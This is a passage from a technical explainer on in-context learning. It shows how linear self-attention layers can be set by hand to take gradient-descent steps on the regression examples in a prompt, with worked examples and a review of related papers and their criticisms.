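# How self-attention layers can be set to perform gradient descent on the examples in a prompt

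## Attention, in-context regression and gradient descent

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to pick up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay as they were. Suppose the input to a language model reads

1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →

A good model continues with 12. Answering changes none of its weights, so it must get from two data points to "multiply by three" within the forward pass, meaning one run of the network from input to output. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this kind of learning "in-context learning". They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task at that moment or recognises one from its training.

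Almost all current language models are transformers, networks whose central operation is attention. One proposal is that a transformer's forward pass can run an ordinary learning algorithm on the examples in the prompt. The main candidate is gradient descent, which reduces error step by step and which engineers also use to train the network itself. Part of this proposal can be proved without experiments, by choosing the attention weights by hand and showing that the forward pass then computes what the algorithm would compute. Such proofs mostly concern linear regression. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that this is because statisticians already know the right answers for linear regression, so researchers can compare the network with them.

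### The prompt as a data set

Much of the later work follows the setup in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022). For each prompt, they draw a random weight vector $w$ of 20 numbers and random inputs $x_i$ of the same length, all from a standard Gaussian distribution. They label each input with $y_i = w^\top x_i$. The network receives these labelled examples, or context pairs, followed by an unlabelled input $x$, the query, and has to output $w^\top x$. Each prompt has its own $w$, so the network can't succeed by memorising a single rule.

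Their transformer had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and it was not trained on text. It trained for 500,000 steps, with 64 new prompts at each step. They then measured its squared error on new prompts and divided it by 20, so that a network that always output zero would score about 1. With 20 context pairs the error was 0.02, and with 40 it was 0.0006. Least squares reaches zero at 20 pairs, since 20 noise-free equations determine 20 unknowns. The network cannot have reached these errors by looking up a weight vector from training, because even the best of the 32 million it trained on would leave an error of around 0.2 on a given new prompt.

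Pretrained language models have a similar skill with numbers written as text. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 input-output pairs from randomly drawn functions, some smooth and some rough. With more examples, the models' errors fell towards those of a statistical method that knew the distribution of the functions. The errors also stayed well below the error expected from copying the label of the nearest input. However, many different procedures could produce these learning curves.

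### One attention layer

A transformer holds its input as a list of vectors, the tokens. In a language model a token stands for a word or a piece of one. In most constructions it is a column that stacks an input on its label:

$$e_i = \begin{pmatrix} x_i \\ y_i \end{pmatrix} \ (i = 1,\dots,N), \qquad e_{N+1} = \begin{pmatrix} x \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last column is the query token, and its zero keeps a place for the missing label.

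The attention layer comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. It multiplies each token by three weight matrices and so produces a query vector $q_j = W_Q e_j$, a key $k_i = W_K e_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V e_i$. (The query vector is a different thing from the query: every token has a query vector, while a prompt has only one unlabelled input.) The inner product $k_i^\top q_j$ scores how well token $i$ matches token $j$. The softmax function then turns the scores for token $j$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

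$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \exp(k_l^\top q_j)}.$$

With these weights the layer averages the values, multiplies the average by an output projection $P$, and adds the result to the old token:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ij}\, v_i .$$

Adding the old token is called the residual connection. Because of it, a layer only has to supply a correction to the token, which will be important when each layer represents one step of an algorithm.

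The sums here run over the context pairs alone. This is common in the literature because the query has no label to contribute, and authors enforce it with a mask that removes the last token from the keys and values. Practical transformers have several more parts. Vaswani and colleagues divide the scores by the square root of the key dimension, a factor that $W_Q$ can absorb. They also run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combine the outputs. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. Layer normalisation also rescales the tokens, but many constructions omit both it and the feed-forward network.

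The prompt from the beginning shows how the softmax limits the output. Suppose the keys are the inputs 1 and 2, the values are the labels 3 and 6, and the query is 4. The scores are then 4 and 8, the softmax weights are about 0.018 and 0.982, and the weighted average is 5.95. Whatever the scores, this average always lies between 3 and 6, so reaching 12 requires $P$ or other parts of the network.

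### Taking out the softmax

Linear self-attention drops the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \,(k_i^\top q_j) \;=\; e_j + P W_V \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i e_i^\top \Big) W_K^\top W_Q\, e_j .$$

In the example the sum is now $3 \cdot 4 + 6 \cdot 8 = 60$, before $P$ rescales it. The weights no longer add up to 1 and may be negative, so the output can lie anywhere.

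In the right-hand form, the layer uses the context only through the matrix $\sum_i e_i e_i^\top$, whose blocks include $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ and $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. The gradient of a regression loss is built from these same two sums, which don't depend on the order of the pairs. Only the products $P W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the output, so many different settings of the four matrices give the same layer.

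von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, describe the missing softmax as their only departure from the standard attention layer. It is a real departure, though less exotic than it was. According to Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, recent models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 interleave linear attention layers with full softmax ones. The motive is cost. The work of softmax attention grows with the square of the input length, while linear attention makes do with a memory of fixed size. The linear layers in these models often have extra gates or different update rules, so a theorem about the bare formula above does not automatically apply to them.

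### Least squares and why descent can be slow

Now take the context pairs as a data set and fit a linear model $x \mapsto Wx$ to them. The usual measure of misfit is the least-squares loss

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2 , \qquad \nabla L(W) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top .$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the other way:

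$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \nabla L(W) = W + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W x_i)\, x_i^\top .$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The difference $y_i - W x_i$ is the residual of pair $i$, the part of the label that the model does not yet explain. (The residual connection shares only the name.)

For the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), the gradient is $2.5\,(W - 3)$. With $W = 0$ initially and $\eta = 0.2$, the first step gives $W = 1.5$, the second gives 2.25, and every further step halves the distance to 3. The prediction for the query 4 rises from 0 to 6, 9 and 10.5, approaching 12. The 6 after the first step equals the linear-attention sum of 60 multiplied by $\eta/N = 0.1$, and the constructions prove that this match holds in general.

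With more than one input dimension the speed depends on the direction. Write $S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, and let $W^*$ be a minimiser of $L$. Then $\nabla L(W) = (W - W^*)\,S$, and after $t$ steps

$$W_t - W^* = (W_0 - W^*)(I - \eta S)^t .$$

Along an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step therefore multiplies the error by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The online explainer *Why Momentum Really Works* shows that descent converges only if $0 < \eta\lambda < 2$ for every eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits $\eta$, and the error along directions with small eigenvalues hardly shrinks. Even with the best single $\eta$, the error in the slowest direction shrinks only to $(\kappa - 1)/(\kappa + 1)$ of its previous size at each step, where $\kappa = \lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ is the condition number.

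Ordinary data can make $\kappa$ large. If two input coordinates are independent and one varies ten times as widely as the other, $\kappa$ is about 100, the factor is 0.98, and cutting the error to a tenth takes about 115 steps, compared with three at $\kappa = 2$. A transformer that uses one layer per step would need more layers for this than the 96 in GPT-3. Much of the later theory therefore concerns ways to improve the conditioning, for instance with a preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies the gradient to rescale the step in different directions.

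When there are fewer context pairs than input dimensions, some eigenvalues are zero and gradient descent never moves in those directions. Starting from $W_0 = 0$, it ends at the smallest $W$ that fits the pairs. For noise-free labels, this is the true weight vector projected onto the space that the inputs span. Garg and colleagues found that the gradient of their trained network's output with respect to the query aligned almost perfectly with that projection. This is consistent with gradient descent, but also with any other method that reaches the same least-squares solution.

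### Two learning processes and two losses

Two kinds of learning are now in play, and both may be gradient descent. Engineers train the transformer by adjusting its weights, which the symbol $\theta$ collects, to reduce the training loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\, \lVert \hat y_\theta - y \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat y_\theta$ is the network's prediction for the query of a prompt, $y$ is the correct label, and the average runs over random prompts. Von Oswald and colleagues draw a new batch of regression tasks at every training step, in most experiments with ten context pairs and ten input dimensions, so that the network never meets the same task twice. Once training ends, $\theta$ stays put.

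The other process, if it occurs at all, takes place inside one forward pass and concerns one prompt. It reduces the in-context loss $L(W)$ by changing $W$, a small internal model that exists only in the activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an output. The network need not store $W$ explicitly, as long as the tokens carry predictions that such a model would make. The ordinary matrix products of attention have to compute the inner gradient, since there is no separate backward pass for it. The inner learning rate $\eta$ is part of $\theta$, so training tunes it.

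From the outside, a network of this kind is a statistical procedure that takes in data and returns a prediction. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) notes that ordinary least squares is also an in-context learner for linear models. The transformer differs in that its procedure can itself be learned through optimisation over many prompts. The names of the losses can mislead readers of the literature. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) call the training loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ the "in-context loss".

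The symbols keep these meanings throughout:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $N$, $d$ | number of context pairs; length of each input |
| $x$, $\hat y$ | the query; the prediction for it |
| $e_i$ | token $i$, usually $x_i$ stacked on $y_i$ |
| $W_Q, W_K, W_V, P$ | weight matrices of an attention layer, part of $\theta$ |
| $W$, $W_0$ | internal linear model; its starting value (for a single output, $W = w^\top$) |
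| $\eta$ | learning rate of the inner descent |
| $S$, $\kappa$ | the average of $x_i x_i^\top$; its condition number |

### What a construction is

A construction is an explicit choice of $\theta$ together with a proof that the forward pass then computes a given algorithm. Two papers gave constructions for gradient descent in late 2022. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) first showed that a single transformer layer can perform elementary operations such as copying an entry from one token to another or multiplying two blocks of numbers. They then chained these operations into one gradient step on one context pair, using a fixed number of layers and a width proportional to $d$. Von Oswald and colleagues, whose paper was published at a conference in 2023, needed only a single linear self-attention layer to take a step on all the pairs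 at once.

A construction proves that some weights implement gradient descent, but not that training finds them. It puts an upper bound on the depth and width that an algorithm needs. Akyürek and colleagues describe their result as a bound on what it takes to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm. Training might produce other weights that give the same predictions through a different computation, or a different algorithm that does better on the training prompts, or it might get stuck before reaching either. Ahn and colleagues therefore treat what transformers can express and what they learn in training as separate problems. The second remains open for most architectures. In November 2026, Hagiwara wrote in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* that it was still unclear whether trained transformers have acquired the implementations that theorists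 have constructed.

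## Attention rewritten as a weight update

Linear attention and an ordinary weight matrix are two ways of doing the same calculation. For a query vector $q$, linear attention returns $\sum_i v_i (k_i^\top q)$, where each bracket is a raw score. Matrix multiplication is associative, so the brackets can move: $v_i (k_i^\top q) = (v_i k_i^\top)\, q$. The term $v_i k_i^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th entry of $v_i$ times the $b$-th entry of $k_i$. Every term ends in the same $q$, which therefore comes out of the sum:

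$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i^\top q) \;=\; \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q \;=\; W q .$$

On the left, the layer keeps all $N$ keys and values and compares each key with the query. On the right, it accumulates a fixed-size matrix $W$ as it reads the context, then applies $W$ to the query as any linear layer would. Softmax attention doesn't allow this regrouping because $\exp(k_i^\top q)$ can't be written as a dot product of two finite-length vectors, one computed from the key and the other from the query.

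Suppose two tokens have keys $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ and values 2 and 5. The values follow the rule "twice the first coordinate plus three times the second", so the right answer for the query $(1, 2)$ is 8. The scores are 1 and 3, and attention returns $2 \cdot 1 + 5 \cdot 3 = 17$. The matrix is $2\,(1, 0) + 5\,(1, 1) = (7, 5)$, and applying it to the query also gives $7 + 10 = 17$ rather than 8.

### A trained layer as attention over its training data

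The identity also works in the other direction. Suppose gradient descent trains a linear layer on one example at a time. At step $t$ the layer receives $x_t$ and outputs $z_t = W x_t$. The loss $\ell$ depends on $W$ only through $z_t$, so by the chain rule its gradient is $(\partial \ell / \partial z_t)\, x_t^\top$, an outer product. Each step therefore adds $\delta_t x_t^\top$ to the weights, where $\delta_t = -\eta\, \partial \ell / \partial z_t$ is the error signal. After $T$ steps the output for a new input $x$ is

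$$W_T\, x \;=\; \Big(W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t x_t^\top\Big) x \;=\; W_0\, x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\,(x_t^\top x) .$$

The last sum is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query. This is the dual form of the layer, while the primal form uses a single weight matrix.

We can train a layer on the two tokens from before, starting from $W_0 = 0$ with squared error and $\eta = 0.5$. The first residual is 2, so the error signal is 1 and the weights become $(1, 0)$. The layer then predicts 1 for the second input, whose label is 5. The residual is 4, so the error signal is 2 and the weights become $(1, 0) + 2\,(1, 1) = (3, 2)$. For the query $(1, 2)$, these weights give 7. The dual form also gives $1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 3 = 7$. The keys and scores are the same as in the attention example, but the values have changed from the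 labels 2 and 5 to the error signals 1 and 2. The second error signal also depends on the first update.

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, prove the equivalence for any linear layer inside a deep network. Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at step $t$, and backpropagation supplies $\delta_t$. If a new input is orthogonal to every training input, all the scores are zero and the layer outputs $W_0 x$, as it would have before training. The dual form is an inefficient way to run a network because its memory grows with $T$, which counts every presentation of every example. Irie and colleagues used it on small image classifiers and language models to see which training examples a test input activates.

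### From the perceptron to fast weight programmers

Irie and colleagues stress that none of this mathematics is new. They credit a 1964 paper by Aizerman and colleagues that gave both forms for the perceptron, an early trainable classifier with a single output. The result later became textbook material through support vector machines, which make predictions from weighted comparisons with stored examples.

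A second line of work started from the matrix. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed pairs of networks in which a slow network, trained by gradient descent, writes the weights of a fast one while the input streams in. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, restate the equations. For each input $x_t$, trained matrices $W_a$ and $W_b$ produce two vectors, whose outer product updates the fast weights:

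$$W_t = \sigma\big(W_{t-1} + (W_a x_t)(W_b x_t)^\top\big), \qquad y_t = W_t\, x_t .$$

Here $\sigma$ is an activation function. Removing it and adding a separate query projection for reading gives causal linear attention, in which each token attends to itself and the tokens before it. $W_a$ then corresponds to $W_V$ and $W_b$ to $W_K$. Outer-product memories go back at least to the 1960s, but their designers fixed both the patterns and the rule for storing them. Schmidhuber's slow network learned what to store, and in 1993 he wrote about "internal spotlights of attention".

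Schlag and colleagues showed that the linear transformers of 2020 are such fast weight programmers, apart from a normalising factor. Irie and Gershman (2025) point out in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that, because of this equivalence, attention without softmax is no more powerful than a single fixed-size matrix, even if its store of keys and values keeps growing.

### The memory limit and the delta rule

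A fixed matrix fills up. Reading it with the key of a stored pair $j$ gives

$$W k_j = v_j\, \lVert k_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i^\top k_j) .$$

If the keys have length 1, the first term is the stored value. The remaining terms are interference, and they vanish for every choice of values only if the keys are orthogonal. A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ orthogonal keys. In the two-token example the keys are not orthogonal, so the matrix $(7, 5)$ returns 7 for the first key instead of the stored value, 2.

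Schlag and colleagues tested how many associations attention can store by showing models a list of random key-value pairs and then asking for the value of one key. With 64-dimensional keys, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. When they expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 dimensions, errors began when the number of pairs was close to the number of dimensions. Softmax attention did better than all the linear versions, but had trouble converging fully beyond 500 pairs.

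Adding is also a bad way to revise a memory. Irie and Gershman give the simplest case: present the same pair twice, and the matrix returns $2v$ for its key instead of $v$. The repair is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960 for training simple networks and which Schlag and colleagues moved into the forward pass. The layer first reads what the matrix currently returns for the new key, and writes only the difference:

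$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1} k_t)\, k_t^\top .$$

The factor $\beta_t$, which the network computes from the current token, sets how far the new value replaces the old one. If the key has length 1 and $\beta_t = 1$, the updated matrix returns exactly $v_t$ for that key, and repeating the same pair doesn't change the matrix. The training run in the example above followed this rule with $\beta_t = 0.5$ at every step.

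The rule corrects the entry it is writing, but it can still introduce errors in older ones. Storing the two example tokens with $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$ (the second key has squared length 2) gives the matrix $(3.5, 1.5)$. This matrix returns the correct value, 5, for the second key. For the first key it returns 3.5 instead of 2, which is much closer than the 7 from pure addition.

In a second test, Schlag and colleagues drew 40 pairs from 20 keys, so that keys received new values along the way, and asked for a key's latest value. Additive updates failed, and the delta rule outperformed every alternative they tried. They also trained language models on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. In models of 40 million parameters, the delta rule lowered the test perplexity of linear attention from 38.3 to 35.5, compared with 34.1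 for softmax attention. In models of 90 million parameters that carried their fast weights from one text segment to the next without a reset, perplexity was above 260 with additive updates and 29.4 with the delta rule.

Later models with the delta rule can also do things that additive ones cannot, such as tracking whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. But according to Irie and Gershman, softmax transformers are still much better at precise retrieval.

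### Which loss each rule descends

The delta rule is a gradient step on a squared error, with the key as input and the value as target. Irie and Gershman work out a corresponding loss for many current architectures. In each case, one gradient step on the loss of the current key-value pair gives the update:

| Rule | Update of $W$ | Loss for the current pair |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (linear attention) | $W + v k^\top$ | $-v^\top W k$ |
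| Additive with decay (RetNet, Mamba2) | $\lambda W + v k^\top$ | $-v^\top W k + \frac{1-\lambda}{2} \lVert W \rVert_F^2$ |
| Oja's rule (OjaNet) | $W + \eta\, v\,(k - W^\top v)^\top$ | $-v^\top W k + \frac{1}{2} \lVert W^\top v \rVert^2$ |
| Delta rule (DeltaNet) | $W + \eta\,(v - Wk)\, k^\top$ | $\frac{1}{2} \lVert v - Wk \rVert^2$ |
| Delta rule with decay | $\lambda W + \eta\,(v - Wk)\, k^\top$ | $\frac{1}{2} \lVert v - Wk \rVert^2 + \frac{1-\lambda}{2\eta} \lVert W \rVert_F^2$ |

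In the table, $\lVert W \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, gradually shrinks the contribution of earlier tokens. RetNet keeps $\lambda$ constant, while Mamba2 computes it from the input.

The additive loss keeps falling as $Wk$ grows in the direction of $v$, so it has no minimum. Its gradient, $-v k^\top$, doesn't depend on $W$, so the update for a pair is the same whether or not $W$ already maps $k$ to $v$. A squared error has a minimum at $Wk = v$, where its gradient is zero. Plain linear attention can still take a least-squares step, but only if its weights are set so that the values entering it are already regression errors. Some newer layers solve the regression fully instead of taking single steps.

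### Meta-gradients in GPT

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, carried the dual form over to pretrained language models. Let the columns of $X'$ be the tokens of the examples in the prompt, and those of $X$ the tokens of the query text. They drop the softmax and the scaling factor and split the attention output in two:

$$\big(W_V X (W_K X)^\top + W_V X' (W_K X')^\top\big)\, q \;=\; (W_{\text{zero}} + \Delta W)\, q .$$

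Without examples, only $W_{\text{zero}}$ would remain, so the examples act like an update $\Delta W$ to it. The values $W_V X'$ have the same position here as the error signals in the dual form of a trained layer, so Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients". They interpret in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning (fine-tuning is further training of a model's weights on a task), in which GPT computes meta-gradients from the examples during its forward pass and applies them through attention.

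The analogy is the weakest part of the argument. Moving the brackets is valid for any values. If the values in the two-token example were −7 and 100 instead of 2 and 5, there would still be a matrix that does the same job. For the values to be error signals, each $v_i$ would have to equal $-\eta$ times the derivative of some loss at the model's current prediction, and the algebra supplies neither the loss nor the prediction. Ren and Liu (2023) make a similar complaint in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, calling the comparison more of a formal resemblance because it leaves the loss and the training data unspecified.

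They then supply both. With $W_K x_i$ as inputs and $W_V x_i$ as labels, an attention layer's output equals the prediction of a linear model in feature space after one gradient step on

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\eta D} \sum_i (W_V x_i)^\top\, W \phi(W_K x_i) .$$

Here $D$ is a normalising constant and $\phi$ is a feature map chosen so that the result also covers softmax attention. Apart from $D$ and $\phi$, this is the additive loss from the table. This loss fits every attention layer, including one with random weights, so it can't be used to tell whether a layer learns from its examples.

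Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in GPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification data sets with up to 32 examples. To match in-context learning, the fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and used each example once, in prompt order. In the smaller model, in-context learning correctly classified 86% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in-context learning was more accurate than fine-tuning on all six data sets in that model (92.7% against 73.9% on one set of film reviews), and any accurate classifier would get many of the same cases right. The shifts that the two methods produced in the attention outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.19, against 0.002 for random shifts.

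*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) reran the comparison on the smaller model and found two faults. First, the original measure rescaled the output vectors to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples, so this shared part no longer cancelled. Two unrelated random shifts can then reach a similarity of 0.25. Without the rescaling, the average similarity fell from 0.19 to 0.10. Second, the original comparison had no untrained baseline. An untrained model, which cannot learn in context, scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five data sets. On another measure, which compares changes in attention scores, the trained model scored higher on three of the five.

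There is also a structural mismatch, because fine-tuning adjusts a layer with gradients that come back through all the later layers, whereas in a forward pass a layer can use only the output of earlier layers. When Deutch and colleagues gave every layer its own loss instead, the average similarity of the output shifts rose to 0.17, which is still low. Their criticism does not apply to the constructions for regression, because Dai and colleagues describe gradient descent on GPT itself, while the regression constructions perform gradient descent on the in-context loss of a small internal model.

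### Context as a change to the next layer's weights

Another result keeps the softmax and moves the weight update from attention to the feed-forward network behind it, a multilayer perceptron or MLP. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from a block in which attention feeds an MLP with first weight matrix $U$. Let $a$ be the attention output for the query token alone and $a_C$ the output for the same token with the context $C$ in front. They look for a change $\Delta U$ that makes up for deleting the context, so that $(U + \Delta U)\, a = U a_C$. Many matrices satisfy this equation. As long as $a$ is not zero, the one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

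$$\Delta U = \frac{U (a_C - a)\, a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2} .$$

Multiplying $\Delta U$ by $a$ confirms the formula. Since $a^\top a = \lVert a \rVert^2$, the result is $U(a_C - a)$, which is exactly the change the context makes to the output of the MLP's first layer. For example, with $U = (1, 1)$, $a = (2, 0)$ and $a_C = (2, 3)$, the layer computes 2 without context and 5 with it. The formula gives $\Delta U = (1.5, 0)$, so the updated weights are $(2.5, 1)$, and applying them to $a$ also gives 5. The update is a column times a row, so it has rank one, and it doesn't change how $U$ acts on directions orthogonal to $a$. The theorem states only that the output would be the same if the weights were updated this way, and the hardware never computes $\Delta U$.

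The formula needs no assumption about the attention layer, so it holds for softmax attention and recurrent networks, with trained or random weights, and for prompts that contain no examples. As with the dual form, this generality limits what the formula can explain. If the context grows one token at a time, the updates form a sequence that Dherin and colleagues write as gradient descent with a new loss at each step. They concede that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way by choosing a linear loss to fit each change, but argue that the important part is the particular gradient, which measures how much each new token changes the attention output.

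The update also depends on the query through $a$ and $a_C$, so each query gets its own weights, whereas a model that had learned a rule from its examples would apply the same weights to every new input. To get closer to a single update, Dherin and colleagues took a one-block transformer trained on linear regression and fitted one fixed matrix per context to the updates for up to 100 queries. As they included more queries in the fit, the predictions made with this matrix for new queries approached those of the full model. In another regression experiment, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning of the MLP. This is better evidence of learning than the theorem, though it comes from a task the network was trained on.

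The original theorem also simplified the transformer block: the residual connection did not pass the query token itself into the MLP. In December 2025, Innocenti and Achour, in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to standard blocks with layer normalisation, at any depth and any token position. If $g_i$ is everything that enters the MLP at position $i$ with the context present, and $f$ what enters it for the query alone, the update is

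$$\Delta U_i = \frac{U (g_i - f)\, f^\top}{\lVert f \rVert^2} ,$$

together with a shift in the MLP's output bias. In a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the predictions from the formula matched those of the ordinary forward pass. Such a match confirms the algebra, but not that the updates reduce an error on the task. Innocenti and Achour leave the analysis of models trained on language to future work, along with answers longer than one token.

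## One layer that takes one gradient step

Linear attention can take a gradient step on a least-squares loss only if its values are regression errors. The tokens contain labels instead, so the layer must first turn the labels into errors. Von Oswald and colleagues give weights in their Proposition 1 that let a single layer do both.

### Changing the labels instead of the weights

Gradient descent changes $W$, whereas an attention layer can only change its tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues get around this by rewriting the loss. Let $W_0$ be the starting weights and $\Delta W = -\eta \nabla L(W_0)$ the change from one step. The loss after the step is

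$$L(W_0 + \Delta W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N \lVert (W_0 + \Delta W)x_i - y_i \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N \lVert W_0 x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i) \rVert^2 .$$

The right-hand side is the loss of the old weights on a data set with each label $y_i$ replaced by $y_i - \Delta W x_i$. Suppose a label is 10 and a step raises the prediction from 4 to 7, leaving a residual of 3. Keeping the prediction at 4 and lowering the label to 7 gives the same residual. So the layer has to keep the input part of each token and subtract $\Delta W x_j$ from the label part.

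### The weights and the proof

Write $I_x$ and $I_y$ for identity matrices of the size of an input and of a label. The weights are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I_x & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I_y \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I .$$

Multiplying them with the tokens gives

$$k_i = \begin{pmatrix} x_i \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad q_j = \begin{pmatrix} x_j \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_i = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ W_0 x_i - y_i \end{pmatrix}.$$

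The keys and query vectors drop the label, so the score $k_i^\top q_j$ is just $x_i^\top x_j$. The value drops the input and has minus the residual in place of the label. The layer sums over the context and multiplies by $P$:

$$P \sum_{i=1}^N v_i\,(k_i^\top q_j) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (W_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top x_j \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -\Delta W x_j \end{pmatrix}.$$

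The last step of the proof uses the formula for the gradient descent update, $\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (W_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top$. The residual connection adds the result to the old token, which becomes $(x_j,\; y_j - \Delta W x_j)$.

The proof holds however the data were generated, even if the labels are noisy or don't depend linearly on the inputs. It does require each input and its label to be in the same token already, which in ordinary text an earlier layer would have to arrange. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, present the version with $W_0 = 0$ and list its other conditions, including no softmax and no normalisation layers. They warn against using the construction to explain in-context learning in practice, because practical transformers violate these conditions.

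The inputs can also combine several kinds of information. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the construction to a simplified model of systems that look up documents before answering. Each token has a feature $x_1$ from the question, a feature $x_2$ from the documents and a label, and the internal model is $W_1 x_1 + W_2 x_2$. Stacking the two features into one longer input reduces this to the case in Proposition 1.

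### Reading out the prediction

The same weights act on the query token. Von Oswald and colleagues start its label slot at $-W_0 x$, which is minus the prediction of the starting model. The layer subtracts $\Delta W x$, and the slot ends at

$$-W_0 x - \Delta W x = -(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x .$$

Multiplying by $-1$ gives the updated model's prediction. This sign change is necessary because the layer has to subtract $\Delta W x_i$ from the context labels and, since it treats all tokens alike, it also subtracts $\Delta W x$ from the query. Transformers usually end with a projection matrix, which can apply the sign change. If $W_0 = 0$, the slot starts at zero, as in the usual prompt format.

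Li and colleagues reverse the sign of the whole update, so the query gains $\Delta W x$ and its sign doesn't need to be flipped. But their context labels then become $y_i + \Delta W x_i$, which moves them in the wrong direction. This does no harm in a single layer, where only the query's slot matters, but a second layer with the same weights would compute its update from the wrong errors.

### An example with two context pairs

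Let the context pairs be (1, 0) with label 2 and (1, 1) with label 3. Both labels follow the rule "twice the first coordinate plus the second", so the right answer for the query (0, 1) is 1. With $W_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 1$, one gradient step gives

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,2\,(1, 0) + 3\,(1, 1)\,\big] = (2.5,\; 1.5),$$

and the prediction for the query is 1.5.

In the attention layer the two values are −2 and −3, and $P$ multiplies by ½. For each token we need its scores with the two keys:

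| Token | Input | Label slot before | Scores | Label slot after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 and 1 | −0.5 |
| Second pair | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 and 2 | −1 |
| Query | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 and 1 | −1.5 |

After the sign flip, the query's slot gives $(2 \cdot 0 + 3 \cdot 1)/2 = 1.5$, as before.

The context slots now contain the new residuals. The updated model predicts 2.5 and 4 where the labels are 2 and 3, so it overshoots by 0.5 and 1. The loss falls from $(4 + 9)/4 = 3.25$ to $(0.25 + 1)/4 = 0.3125$. The step removes about 90% of the loss on the context, but the prediction for the query is 50% too high.

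A second layer could continue from these residuals because Proposition 1 updates every token. Naim and colleagues doubt this and write that deeper versions require different techniques. They would be right if a layer updated only the query token, because the context labels would then still be 2 and 3, and a second layer would repeat the first step and move the prediction to 3.

The construction depends on the length of the prompt, because $P$ contains the factor $1/N$. If we write each of the two pairs twice and keep the same weights, the regression problem stays the same, but the sums double, which has the same effect as setting $\eta = 2$. The step now ends at $W = (5, 3)$, and the loss rises from 3.25 to 8.5. Ahn and colleagues instead put the factor $1/N$ into the definition of the layer, so that the factor adjusts to the length of each prompt.

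### Why the query stays out of the keys and values

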